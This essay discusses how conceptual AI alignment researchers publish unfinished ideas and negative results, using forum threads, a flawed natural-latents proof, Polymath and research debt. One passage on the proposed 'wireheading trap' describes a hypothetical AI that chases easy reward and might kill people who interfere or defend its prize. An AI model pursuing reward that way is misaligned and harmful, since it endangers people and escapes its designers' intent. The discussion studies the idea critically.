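# Norms for publishing partial and negative results in conceptual alignment research

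## What is a partial or negative result when the work is conceptual?

Conceptual alignment research is work on AI alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to do what people intend, whose main product is an argument, definition, framework or theorem rather than an experiment. Researchers publish much of it on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, often before it is finished. They may post a rough idea, a plan of work, a proof with a gap, or an account of something that didn't work. No editor has to approve a draft, so authors must judge for themselves when such material is worth publishing and how to label it. This is hardest for people doing theory alone outside any institution, who have no colleagues nearby to read their drafts.

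adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, drew the line between the two kinds of work. On the conceptual side he put attempts to clear up confusion about notions such as deception or power-seeking, along with the search for solutions to the problems this turns up. Applied work tests those ideas by experiment, or adapts existing fields such as reinforcement learning to alignment questions. He meant to sort pieces of research, not researchers, and he granted that some work falls in the middle.

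A small example is a project that Santiago Cifuentes, a research fellow in agent foundations (roughly, the mathematical study of what agents are), describes in *Open Thread Winter 2025/26* on LessWrong. He wants to extend earlier results about which agents contain "world models" and to define the term more generally. Loosely, a world model is something inside an agent that tracks how its surroundings would respond to its actions. The definition matters because anyone who could find a world model inside an AI system might learn what the system expects its actions to do. But no experiment settles whether a definition is right, so people apply it to cases and try to prove things with it to see whether it fails.

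### Why nobody can say when the work is done

In complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to compute, a paper might prove a lower bound or give a faster algorithm, and a trained reader can tell whether it succeeded. Alignment has little work that can be judged this way. Researchers call it preparadigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and describes a field without agreed problems, methods or standards of success. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explainer from the group that runs Cifuentes's fellowship, says that researchers share no set of concepts, theories and methods but do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm. That seems fair, but two people can agree that agency needs explaining and still have no idea what the other would accept as an explanation.

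adamShimi had the impression that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for years the main home of conceptual work, wanted to put every related philosophical problem into mathematics and then build an aligned system from the result. In the comments under his post, Rob Bensinger replied on MIRI's behalf that the aim had always been to become less confused about things like optimisation and reasoning, and conceded that MIRI "did a terrible job of articulating this". If a well-read outsider and an insider disagree about a research programme's purpose, they are unlikely to agree on whether it is finished.

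Rigorous mathematics doesn't settle the matter either, because people can still dispute the definitions behind a complete proof. Both members of the pair used Judea Pearl's theory of causality as an example of mathematics clearing up a philosophical confusion. But adamShimi pointed out that Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had since argued, in his work on finite factored sets, that Pearl's account had gaps and some unwarranted assumptions.

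In Kuhn's account, an approach gains standing by solving problems that practitioners, including rivals, already consider acute. This rough test works well enough for recognising success in hindsight, but it is much less useful to an author deciding whether to publish. The definition of a partial result therefore has to rely on the author's judgement. A partial result is an idea, proof or framework that someone publishes before considering it finished or knowing that it works.

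### Kinds of unfinished publication

A half-formed idea is a hunch, backed by some reasoning, that its author can't yet state precisely enough for anyone to prove wrong. An example is "Perhaps a system has a world model when something can surprise it." Readers can say whether this sounds promising and suggest what "surprise" might mean, but they can't yet check whether it's true.

Shortform, which LessWrong now calls quick takes, is a forum format for brief notes that readers hold to a lower standard than a full post. A note can contain a half-formed idea or a complete three-line counterexample, so the format doesn't indicate whether the work is finished. Some authors also begin a text with an "epistemic status", a line where they state how sure they are and how they produced the text.

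Research-agenda posts are odder, since the document may be polished while the research has barely begun. They state which problems a researcher or group means to solve, in what order, and why that would help. An agenda on world models might propose to define them first for agents that see everything around them, then for agents that see only part of it, and finally to look for them in neural networks. A reader can object to the order, or doubt that the last step follows from the earlier ones, even when there are no theorems to examine.

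A partial proof makes clear exactly what remains to be proved. The author states a theorem and proves a special case, or proves the whole theorem assuming a lemma that is still unproven. Someone else can then work on that lemma without sharing any of the author's intuitions, which is rarely possible with a hunch.

Looser publishing creates two problems, clutter and premature framing. Clutter is published material that takes more of readers' time than it is worth and makes better work harder to find. Premature framing means settling the terms people use to discuss a problem before anyone knows whether those terms fit it.

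### Kinds of negative result

A negative result is a finding that an approach, a definition or a claimed guarantee fails, together with the reason it fails. The Alignment Journal has its own list of what qualifies.

Suppose a machine has two buttons and a lamp. The left button always lights the lamp, and the right button lights it with probability *p* < 1. An agent's only task is to light the lamp, and it does this perfectly by always pressing left. Someone then claims that any agent that performs its task perfectly must contain a world model, in the sense that an observer could work out from the agent's behaviour how the machine responds to each button.

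The lamp agent is a counterexample because it performs perfectly, yet observers can't infer the value of *p* from its behaviour. One such case refutes a universal claim, though the claimant can revise it, for instance by restricting it to agents with many different tasks.

An impossibility theorem shows that no method of a certain kind can work. One such theorem covers all procedures that estimate *p* from the lamp agent's behaviour alone. The agent presses left whether *p* is 0.2 or 0.7, so a procedure receives the same input in both cases and can only guess between them, however much computing power it has. The theorem doesn't cover procedures that inspect the agent's internals. It also doesn't cover an agent that must also choose between the right button and lotteries with known odds of lighting the lamp. That agent takes the button when *p* is higher than the lottery's odds and the lottery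 when *p* is lower, so an observer can narrow down *p* by varying the odds.

A refutation here shows that an argument fails, which removes a reason to believe its conclusion but doesn't by itself establish the opposite. For example, somemight argue that perfect performance requires predicting what each button does, that prediction requires a model, and that the lamp agent must therefore have a model of both buttons. The first premise is false, since the agent can perform perfectly by always pressing left, which requires no prediction about the right button. The conclusion could still be true, because the agent may have a good model of the right button and never use it.

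Failed formalisation is messier, and probably closer to most theorists' daily work. Suppose a researcher defines a world model as any internal state that varies with the state of the surroundings. A thermostat then has a world model, which seems too generous. She tightens the definition to require that the agent correctly predict the effect of every available action, which excludes humans. Both definitions fail because neither specifies which facts matter to the agent's purposes. If she can explain this, she has a negative result that bears on other definitions too.

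A failed approach is a line of work that its author has dropped, whether or not the reason can be stated precisely. A researcher who can report only that she spent eight months on an idea and lost interest has a failed approach. Work abandoned without a reason belongs in any list of negative outcomes, but strictly speaking it is not a negative *result*.

### How this differs from an empirical null

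In experimental science, a null result means a study looked for an effect and didn't find one. A reader can weigh it without knowing why the effect was absent, because it comes with a sample size and usually a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if there were no effect. It may also come with a confidence interval, a range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. A narrow interval around zero makes a large effect unlikely, while a wide one leaves the question largely open. Other researchers can also pool several such studies and learn more than they could from any single one.

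A conceptual failure has none of this apparatus. Eight months of bad definitions are not a sample, because one person produced them, each attempt shaped the next, and nobody can say what population of possible definitions they came from. The failure's value depends on whether the reason for it also applies to other attempts.

One can test whether a failure teaches anything beyond the failed attempt by asking what the failure depended on. The impossibility argument about the lamp depended only on the fact that the agent behaves identically in worlds that differ, so it applies to every proposal to recover *p* from that agent's behaviour alone, including proposals nobody has made yet. A proof that failed because of an algebra mistake teaches almost nothing beyond the mistake itself.

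If several capable people try different approaches to a problem and all give up, that is some evidence that the problem is hard, even if none of them explains why they failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people tried and how independent their approaches were, and a reader of one abandoned project usually knows neither. When researchers do explain a failure, a mistaken explanation can scare people away from a good idea. But readers can check the explanation with pen and paper, which they can't do with most experiments.

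### Where the field publishes, and why

LessWrong is a public discussion site where readers vote on posts and comments. In 2018 its team launched the Alignment Forum, a narrower venue that uses the same code and database. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), some 50 to 100 members could post directly and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. Anyone else could submit a piece for review and expect a decision within three days, with at least a one-sentence explanation if it was rejected. The piece went up on LessWrong in the meantime, whatever the outcome. This review queue was an improvement on the earlier experience of at least one applicant. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability describes applying for membership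 twice in 2020 and never hearing back.

The FAQ also explains that the team built a forum, where it might once have founded a journal, because it believes researchers in a preparadigmatic field need to share their thinking quickly. A forum offers immediate publication, ratings from many readers and easy linking. As a rule of thumb, anything one would bring up at a research workshop or with a colleague in the lab is welcome. The standard for membership is much higher, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to qualify. In effect, members most readily welcome rough work from authors they already trust, while a stranger's rough idea starts on LessWrong and reaches the Forum only if it is promoted.

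Authors also had few alternatives. In 2021, adamShimi wrote that machine-learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual work, apart from some in workshops. He was replying to Ryan Carey, who thought alignment researchers should try to publish in those venues because they were becoming more open to safety papers. But Carey named two works as very hard to publish there, and adamShimi noted that both are conceptual. They are "Logical Inductors", on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, and "AI safety via debate", on having AI systems argue before a human judge.

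Carey was right about the general trend. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that the number of AI safety papers at the conferences it covers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). These totals don't show how much of the growth was in conceptual work.

### Counting posts and papers

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, tried to measure how the field divided its output. On 21 March 2022 they copied the posts on both forums, except event announcements. They gathered alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv by extending a 2020 bibliography by hand. They found 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 papers. Output across the two platforms had grown from fewer than 20 items a year in 2017 to more than 400.

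They then used a language model to turn each item's title and abstract, or its opening paragraphs, into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and grouped similar items into five clusters. They labelled the largest, with 988 items, "alignment foundations", which is close to what this field now calls conceptual work. Items in the theoretical clusters came mostly from the Forum, and those in the applied clusters mostly from arXiv. The five most prolific authors in the foundations cluster account for 444 items, about 45% of the cluster if none of them wrote together. The forum version of the study, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, calls the foundations work insular and poorly integrated with applied work.

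The three-to-one ratio of posts to papers may be unreliable. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that their arXiv count dropped sharply after 2019 and suspected that they had missed papers, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it over arXiv's AI section. With the papers it found, the number of papers grew about as fast as the number of posts. Their inventory lists 4,621 papers from that section after filtering, more than twice the number of Forum posts. The classifier was only moderately accurate (0.75 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so many of those papers may have little to do with alignment. The five clusters remained when the team added the new papers, and the finding that theory went to the Forum is probably more reliable than the ratio. Posts and papers are also hard to compare by count because a post may be only a page long.

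The snapshot is also old. Kirchner's team collected its data only weeks before April 2022, when AI posts on LessWrong began to rise sharply, according to the LessWrong team's *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022).

Later counts are larger, but none repeats the comparison. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, leaves out the forums and acknowledges the gap. *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, the successor to Kirchner's collection, holds 14,271 documents but gives no totals by source. The database behind *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 LessWrong post, has close to 4,000 papers. The post's author started from about 350 papers, collected everything that cited at least three of them, and had the AI model Claude pick out the safety research. The author admits that this method under-represents blog posts.

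The closest thing to a joint survey is a yearly review of technical AI safety. According to its *Methodology* page, the 2025 edition drew on all Alignment Forum posts as well as arXiv papers. The reviewers kept about 800 of the more than 3,000 links they collected. They tried to include early-stage work that is hard for outsiders to understand, but say that "in general we fail" and that most of what they found could already be written up as a paper.

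## What does an author gain by posting an unfinished idea?

People who recommend posting half-formed ideas usually expect some mix of five gains. Readers may spot errors before the author has spent months building on them, and some may join the work. Other people can avoid repeating the work, and the author gets credit for the idea. Writing it up may also improve the author's own thinking. An author can get some of these gains by keeping a private draft or showing it to a friend, so the case for posting depends on the others.

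### What happened in the half-baked ideas thread

In June 2022, a LessWrong user who kept having ideas about AI safety but never had time to develop them started the *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* (2022). The user saw the practical choice as posting something half-baked or posting nothing. Others probably faced the same choice, so the user invited them to leave rough ideas as comments, hoping somebody would take up a good one. The thread received 61 comments.

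One commenter proposed "wireheading traps". An AI system wireheads when it finds an easy way to get enormous reward that has little to do with its intended task. The commenter wanted to use this behaviour, which researchers usually treat as a failure, as a safety device. Designers would give the system one harmless action that it values far above everything else and can perform only once it becomes dangerously capable. The example was carving a childish insult into Mount Everest in ten-metre letters. A system with the technology to threaten humanity would carve the insult instead and then have nothing left to do.

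The commenter immediately listed two problems. The system might kill people to stop them interfering, and a weaker system might waste all its time on hopeless attempts at the carving. On the first problem, people replied that a system planning for the long term would also want to protect its prize afterwards. One person suggested attaching the value to an action rather than a state of the world, so that the system could earn it by carving the insult and then shutting itself down. They admitted that this didn't address the second problem, and that a further patch might make the system avoid the trap altogether.

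At least one later post, *Wireheading as containment* on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, lists the thread as a precursor, along with a "wireheading bomb" that Turchin had proposed in 2021. The post considers a different mechanism but gets stuck on much the same objection, that a system with a huge reward has something to protect, and traces it to the Alignment Forum in 2019. The 2022 commenters had therefore independently reached an objection that was already three years old, and the idea itself may not have been new either.

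Other contributors gained less from the thread. One suggested rewarding an AI for being predictable to humans and called the idea "almost certainly horribly wrong somehow", but no one replied to explain what was wrong with it.

Another contributor to the *Half-baked AI Safety ideas thread* reposted "training to generalize", a scheme for teaching a language model to handle unfamiliar material. The model would train on simple text in one language, be scored on how well it handled advanced text it had never seen, and repeat this across many languages and eventually many kinds of task. The contributor had no machine-learning experience beyond linear regression and asked for someone who knew Python to try it, but nobody in the thread answered.

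But this author got better criticism from one informed person who read a draft than from the open thread after publication. The appendix reproduces comments from this reader, who had more expertise than the author and asked whether the scheme was just ordinary training with fewer and larger updates. The reader also compared it with a method that apparently doesn't work well in language models, then proposed a different experiment and predicted the result.

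### Writing exposes problems before anyone replies

Another commenter in the thread thought an AI should care about the future only through how much humans care about it. When someone asked how to turn this into code, the commenter sketched a design in which a neural network would learn the relevant human concepts and ordinary software would use them to choose between plans.

While writing the answer, the commenter noticed two flaws. Software that picks the highest-scoring of many plans will tend to pick one whose score is too high, much as the winner of an auction tends to have overpaid. It may also find plans that score well on the network's imperfect version of a human concept but that humans don't want. The commenter concluded that any approach would face both problems.

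Kane Gregory, a newcomer to LessWrong, posted 25 ideas for feedback. While breaking one down to explain it in a reply, Gregory came across a possible catastrophic failure.

MIRI's *Alignment Research Field Guide* recommends writing up concrete mathematical results partly because a good write-up "often adds a lot to your own understanding". None of this strictly requires publication. A long email would have worked just as well for both authors if someone had replied to ask what they meant. People working alone often don't have such a reader, and a public post is one way to find one.

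### An error in the natural latents work

John Wentworth and David Lorell made a much less obvious mistake, which other people found. They study natural latents, quantities that they hope will remain meaningful to agents who describe the world in different ways. *Natural Latents* (2025), their introduction to the subject, uses the temperature of a gas as an example. Any sizeable chunk of gas in a sealed container gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Once someone knows the temperature, they can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from another chunk some distance away.

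More exactly, a quantity Λ is a natural latent for two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Either observation alone reveals as much about Λ as both together.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent "stochastic" because it may include randomness that no observation reveals. The temperature paired with an unrelated coin flip still qualifies. For a natural latent to be "deterministic", each observation alone must also determine its value, which rules out the coin flip. Both definitions allow small errors. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors that are not much larger. In *$500 Bounty Problem* (April 2025), they offered money for a proof.

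That August they published their own proof and closed the bounty. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2025) sets out one step of it separately. The step starts from a stochastic latent and replaces its value with a fresh random draw that depends only on X₂. By construction, X₂ alone then gives as much information about the new latent as both observations do. The hard part was to show that X₁ alone still gives almost as much. They measured the shortfall with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

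KL divergence is awkward to manipulate, so they shrank the probabilities until the differences between them were tiny, then substituted a simpler formula that works for nearly equal distributions. But the formula needs the *ratio* of the two probabilities to be close to 1, and shrinking both by the same factor doesn't change their ratio. For example, if two distributions give an outcome probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, dividing both by a million makes the difference tiny, but one is still four times the other. Shrinking the probabilities therefore didn't make the simpler formula any more accurate.

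Jeremy Gillen's first comment on the post was that part of the proof "feels like magic". He and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty as a project with Dovetail, the agent-foundations group, but when the bounty closed, they decided to work through the published proof and improve its bound. According to Harwood and Gillen's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), they found the flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days verifying it.

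Gillen and Harwood started from a numerical counterexample, but one of them was so sure it was a computing error that he spent a full day looking for the bug. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples and dismissed them as computing errors too. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood strengthened their counterexample until it was clear that the error in this step had no upper limit. Lorell then wrote in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) that Gillen and Harwood "showed us that we were wrong", and proved a version of the result that uses a different measure of error.

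A private draft probably wouldn't have had every line checked unless it had happened to reach the right person. Several readers congratulated Wentworth and Lorell under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), the post containing the main theorem, and one who wrote a useful summary had read only the opening recap. Gillen and Harwood had their own reasons for checking every line, and Wentworth and Lorell could hardly have known in advance who would.

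The mistake was also worth catching quickly, since the authors expected the theorem to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents". The correction came about two months after publication. The case is good evidence for exposing theory to public checking, but weaker evidence for posting theory that the author knows is incomplete, because the authors believed their proof was finished when they posted it.

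### What a real partial result attracted

Harwood and Gillen's own January 2026 report is a closer test, because they published it without a proof. In their numerical searches, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. They almost proved this for the special case of two yes-or-no variables that are each "yes" half the time, and they described several approaches that hadn't worked.

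One approach used three crude latents, namely a constant, a copy of X and a copy of Y. At least one of these often has a fairly small error. If the pair could show that no stochastic latent does much better than the best of the three, the conjecture would follow.

A reader replied with a counterexample that rules out this approach in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2*k* random bits that share their first *k* bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a perfect natural latent. The constant leaves *k* shared bits unexplained, while copying either string brings in *k* bits that the other string doesn't contain. All three crude latents can therefore be arbitrarily bad as *k* grows, even though a perfect one exists. The reply could save the next person weeks, and the reader could write it only because the post described a plan that hadn't been completed.

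A second reader offered to try to get time on a university supercomputer, but warned that they were not good at following through. On the EA Forum's version of the half-baked thread, *Half-baked ideas thread (EA / AI Safety)*, one commenter invited people to help build a platform connecting funders, talent and ideas. Offers like these are easy to make, and an author shouldn't count one as a collaboration until somebody does some work.

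Lorell's next post attracted people who did. In *Redux* (2026), he announced a new proof of the conjecture after about a month of experiments in which AI models wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof guarantees a deterministic latent with at most 1,771 times the stochastic error. This bound is much weaker than the faulty proof's factor of 9, and numerical tests suggest that the true factor is around 2.

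Readers working with AI models lowered the figure from 1,771 to 698 and later to 96. Another reader reported that the best possible constant is at least 1.948, higher than the 1.838 Lorell had expected. Contributors could tell exactly what would count as progress and could confirm it by computer. The person hoping for a Python programmer in 2022 could offer neither a clear measure of progress nor a way to check it by computer.

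### The Polymath precedent

Mathematicians have tested open collaboration on a larger scale. In early 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, used his blog to ask whether a large group could solve a research problem together in public. In the first Polymath project, participants looked for a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Loosely, the theorem is that a noughts and crosses player who fills a fixed fraction of the cells, however small, must complete a line if the grid has enough dimensions.

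In his rules, Gowers asked participants to post small ideas as they came, even ones that might turn out to be stupid, rather than develop them at length in private. He also wanted comments to be short, polite and easy to follow. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments and had the core of a proof. They later published the proof under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath.

This is probably the best evidence that posting incomplete thoughts can speed up theoretical work, but the conditions were unusually good. Everyone worked on one precisely stated problem, and Gowers brought an initial strategy. He and other leading mathematicians, including Terence Tao, took part throughout, summarised progress and steered the discussion. A participant who posted a wrong idea could expect an expert to find the error within hours or days.

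The half-baked thread had dozens of unrelated proposals and nobody to steer the discussion. Most conceptual alignment work also lacks an agreed test of success, so a group could exchange 800 comments about what "corrigibility" should mean (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it) and still disagree about whether it had made progress. The natural latents conjecture comes much closer to Polymath's conditions. An author with a precise lemma can reasonably take encouragement from the 2009 Polymath project, but has less reason to if the idea is still a loose hunch.

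### Avoiding duplication and getting credit

Publishing a problem doesn't stop people from duplicating each other's work on it. After Lorell announced his new proof in *Redux*, two readers said they had been running AI models on the same conjecture. One had spent about two weeks prompting a model in the background and another week trying to formalize its argument in Lean before giving up. The original bounty described the problem but didn't identify who was still working on it. A short progress note would have been more useful for that than a polished result.

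Some of the duplicated work was useful. Before Lorell posted, a third reader had independently translated the conjecture into Lean without AI help. Checking the new proof against that translation gave some assurance that the AI had proved the intended statement and not an easier one.

A public record of an older idea helps only people who search for it. *Wireheading as containment* reports a search that found two precursors, and it asks readers for closer ones. That search could not have found a private draft. Posting a rough idea can still earn its author little credit, since the paper cites "the wireheading trap thread" without naming the person who thought of the trap.

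Harwood and Gillen received more credit. Lorell thanked them by name for finding the flaw and noted that they had arrived at roughly his constant in their own investigation. This kind of credit depends on publication, and it seems to go more often to a specific counterexample or number than to a suggestion.

### The case for publishing faster

Staff at Conjecture, an AI alignment company, talked to many researchers in interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, and came to believe that a lot of useful knowledge was in short experiments and other unpublished work. In 2022, they encouraged organisations that shared this view to post often and without much polish.

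One commenter agreed enthusiastically and thought that a single full-time day of interpretability work could produce something worth a rough blog post, but had tried to adopt a lower bar for posting and still mostly procrastinated. The commenter also saw academic incentives as an obstacle. If someone else publishes a result first, an academic may find it harder to publish their own version, so discussing partial results openly is a career risk. Researchers who don't want an academic career, including many independent theorists, can share more freely.

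The argument for posting unfinished work is somewhat weaker for conceptual research than for interpretability. Others can reuse the measurement from a day's experiment even if its author misunderstood it, but a day of theorising may produce only an argument, and if that argument is bad, there is often nothing else to reuse. Short counterexamples are the obvious exception.

The EA Forum's moderators addressed another obstacle, authors' embarrassment about unpolished work. In 2022 they proposed a Draft Amnesty Day, a day for encouraging people to post drafts under a banner explaining that the text was unfinished and that the Forum had requested it. They hoped authors would share ideas that otherwise sat in private documents for months, and would find out sooner when an idea didn't work. The Forum later extended the event to a week.

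One commenter on the proposal said they were usually confident in their drafts' conclusions but hadn't polished the writing. An amnesty could encourage such an author to publish work that is already fairly sound. It would help much less if the author can't tell whether the central idea makes sense, and other commenters worried about how much more people would have to read.

### Where to ask first

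Advice on LessWrong for people whose ideas don't feel ready suggests several easier things to try before writing a full post. The easiest is to write notes and reread them a day or two later. Rereading catches missing steps and unclear sentences, but it won't reveal an assumption the author doesn't know they are making.

The next step is to send the draft to a trusted reader. Sharing the training-to-generalize draft this way brought objections, a comparison with existing work and an experiment. MIRI recommends that the reader first help the author express the idea, by restating it in different words and asking what would follow from it. Serious criticism should wait until there is a firm proposal, because before then it can stop the author from explaining the intuition at all. For technical explanations, an intelligent friend from outside the field can also help, mainly by noticing what the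 author forgot to explain.

An AI model is now a plausible early critic too. After one reader of *Redux* said they would prefer a stronger version of the theorem, another posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5, and the first reader accepted that the stronger version was false. But the person who spent two weeks prompting a model said it found and fixed flaws in its own argument dozens of times, and they never learned how much of the result was real. It seems sensible to ask a model for things one can check, such as a counterexample or a formal proof, and to give little weight to its general approval. The LessWrong advice also suggests asking a chatbot to write a post on the same idea. If the result contains everything the author meant to say, the idea may not be new enough.

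Chat servers are the next option, especially for authors who have no trusted reader. LessWrong users and alignment researchers run several on Discord, where an author can ask whether an idea already exists and may get a quick answer from someone who knows the literature. Few people search old chat messages, so these servers are a poor place to establish credit or leave a record. LessWrong has also offered authors with at least 100 karma, the site's reputation points, a button that sends a draft to a staff member for feedback, usually within a day or two. Newcomers may need this help most, but they don't qualify at first.

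A quick take is the first step that leaves a searchable public record. It suits an idea that fits in a few paragraphs and would benefit from feedback, and it can draw objections from strangers without the expectations that come with a full post. Threads for rough ideas serve a similar purpose. *Share AI Safety Ideas*, a later thread of this kind, asked readers to downvote only trolling and spam, but a commenter there still complained that the forum's design scares researchers away.

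If none of this produces useful feedback, the advice is to publish a normal post with "Half-Baked Idea" in the title or an epistemic status saying the idea needs work. A full post has room for definitions, failed attempts and a precise question, which give a stranger something to work on. By then the author should be able to say what kind of answer would help, such as a counterexample, a reference to earlier work or a proof of the missing lemma.

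## What do unfinished posts cost their readers?

Suppose an author skips five hours of editing, and each reader then loses ten minutes working out what a term means or looking for the main claim. If 500 people read the post, they lose about 83 hours in total, because each of them has to repeat the work the author skipped. This is the main complaint about clutter, and it applies to good ideas as well as bad ones.

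If everyone's time counts equally, editing a post is worthwhile when it saves readers more time in total than it takes. Suppose five hours of editing would save each reader ten minutes. The editing would then break even at 30 readers. A note on an obscure lemma might get a dozen readers, who would lose two hours in total, so its author would do better to leave it rough.

Even for a popular post, 83 hours is probably too high, because most people stop reading when they get confused. If 400 of the 500 readers leave after 30 seconds and the other 100 lose the full ten minutes, the total is 20 hours. Editing still saves more time than it takes, but the difference is much smaller.

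The calculation also assumes that the author would otherwise have done the editing. The person who started the half-baked ideas thread thought the real alternative was posting nothing. In that case the five hours are irrelevant, and the post only has to be worth 83 hours of other people's time. Even a hunch can meet that standard if it saves one reader from a three-week dead end, which is about 120 hours of work. But the author can't know in advance whether such a reader exists, and most of the people who lose ten minutes won't be the ones who save three weeks.

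### Research debt

A confusing post can take up people's time for years, as each newcomer struggles with it. Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, named this problem after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that make software quicker to write now but harder to change later. Research debt builds up when nobody digests and explains ideas, and it includes bad notation and clumsy abstractions as well as poor prose. An idea can therefore be publicly available even though almost nobody can absorb it.

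The debt grows quickly with the size of a field. If everyone in a group of ten publishes one idea and reads everyone else's, the group writes ten explanations and does 90 readings. A group of 100 writes ten times as many explanations but has to do 9,900 readings, 110 times as many. Olah and Carter argue that people eventually stop trying to follow everyone and specialize, and the field fragments. Olah's blog posts averaged over 100,000 readers, so the two estimate that saving each reader one second saved about 30 hours per post.

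Hardly any alignment theorist has that many readers, but debt can also build up in a small field, especially if insiders understand an idea much better than their published work suggests. The disagreement between adamShimi and Rob Bensinger about MIRI's purpose looks like an example.

Olah and Carter think it is natural for young ideas to go through a stage of debt, as prototypes do in engineering, so none of this is really an argument against posting early. They object to researchers stopping there. Their remedy is distillation, or reworking an idea until other people can understand it, and they warn that this can take as much effort and insight as the original discovery. They also say researchers rarely get much credit for distillation or build careers on it. The person best placed to tidy up a rough post therefore usually has a good reason to start a new one instead.

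### How much clarity does an author owe?

One essay on the EA Forum, written for people in alignment, argued that authors are almost entirely responsible for making their reasoning clear. Alignment is preparadigmatic and has no textbook to which a writer can refer doubtful readers, as a biologist can with someone who rejects evolution, so a step that seems too obvious to write down may be exactly where a reader disagrees. The essay therefore called for writers to spell out every step, link to their basic assumptions and explain each concept in several ways, "to the point of self-parody".

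In May 2023 the author added a note admitting that the essay itself had several problems with clarity and that small groups with shared assumptions need less explanation. In October the author added a more damaging note, saying that the essay "did not even mention, let alone account for" how someone should post an idea that was half-baked or hard to describe.

Someone with a hunch often doesn't know what the missing step in their argument is, and would never post if they had to find it first. It is more reasonable to ask them to say where the step is missing. "I think this definition excludes thermostats, but I can't show it" is clear, although the idea behind it is unfinished. A sentence like this takes a minute to write and could save each reader from searching for an argument that isn't there. It won't prevent the harm that a misleading term can do once other people adopt it.

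### Do short posts crowd out long ones?

Some EA Forum users want to lower the barriers to posting because many people with something to say find a full post intimidating. In one exchange about short posts, others worried that if the number of posts kept growing, most would spend only a short time on the front page, and that lots of very short posts would make this worse.

One author supported the push for lower barriers but found it demotivating to spend five months and hundreds of hours on a post that stayed on the front page for less than a day. The author could get more engagement by spending five minutes posting a link to someone else's work. Another user suspected that long, careful posts get fewer votes because they interest only a small percentage of readers. Someone replied that this needn't matter much, as long as most of those readers see the post.

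That reply seems right for conceptual alignment research, where a post on natural latents may have only a few dozen useful readers. But they may never see it if it drops off the front page before they next visit. The complaint also differs from one about wasted reading time, since a good three-paragraph note is quick to read but can still displace something that deserved a week of attention.

Users suggested fitting more posts on the front page, perhaps 50% more, or dividing the forum by subject. One person worried that dividing it would split the community, since people interested in the long-term future might never read about animal welfare. Tags that each reader can adjust avoid some of this problem. One reader set theirs to show only the very best posts on some topics and to keep posts on other topics visible for longer. This probably works better for regular readers than for newcomers,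 who have to know the tags exist and choose which ones to adjust.

### The filters between a post and its readers

Forum staff and readers sort posts in several stages, starting with a newcomer's first submission. Good work can get lost at each stage, for different reasons.

On LessWrong, a staff member reads every new user's first post or comment before it goes live. According to *[New] Rejected Content Section*, a post from the site's team, letting weak posts through for users to vote on wastes many people's time, while blocking them makes the site depend on the judgement of a few moderators, who often disagree with each other. The team's compromise is to reject posts but display them on a public page, usually with a reason, so that anyone can look for moderators' mistakes. The team thinks this should make newcomers less afraid to submit, because a bad post gets feedback from one person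 instead of downvotes from many.

The standard reasons for rejecting a new user's post include covering only introductory material about AI, ignoring earlier discussion and starting from strange premises without justifying them. Moderators also want the main point to be obvious from the first couple of paragraphs, and they warn newcomers against sending thousands of words that one serious problem might undermine. These rules are sensible for someone with a long queue to read, but they disadvantage long arguments that only make sense near the end and self-taught theorists who have invented their own vocabulary. A new framework can look like a set of strange premises. One moderator said he couldn't judge new users' fiction from the first few paragraphs and didn't have time to read the rest, and the same must be true of some proofs.

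Readers vote posts up or down, and the votes give authors karma. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the LessWrong team announced that users would need somewhere between 1 and 10 karma points before they could vote. Votes save later readers time, but people can only vote on what they can judge. Several readers congratulated Wentworth and Lorell on a proof that turned out to be wrong. Readers probably make the opposite mistake more often, giving a correct counterexample to a little-known definition few votes because few of them understand it.

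Posts with more votes stay at the top of the EA Forum's front page for longer, which favours posts that people can read and enjoy in five minutes. A proof that takes an evening to check may have dropped off the front page before anyone has finished checking it.

Quick takes reduce clutter by keeping rough notes out of the main list of posts, but participants in the EA Forum exchange had the impression that far fewer people see them. That may be acceptable for a hunch, but it is a poor outcome for a complete three-line counterexample, because the author chose the format for its length and readers take it as a sign of low confidence.

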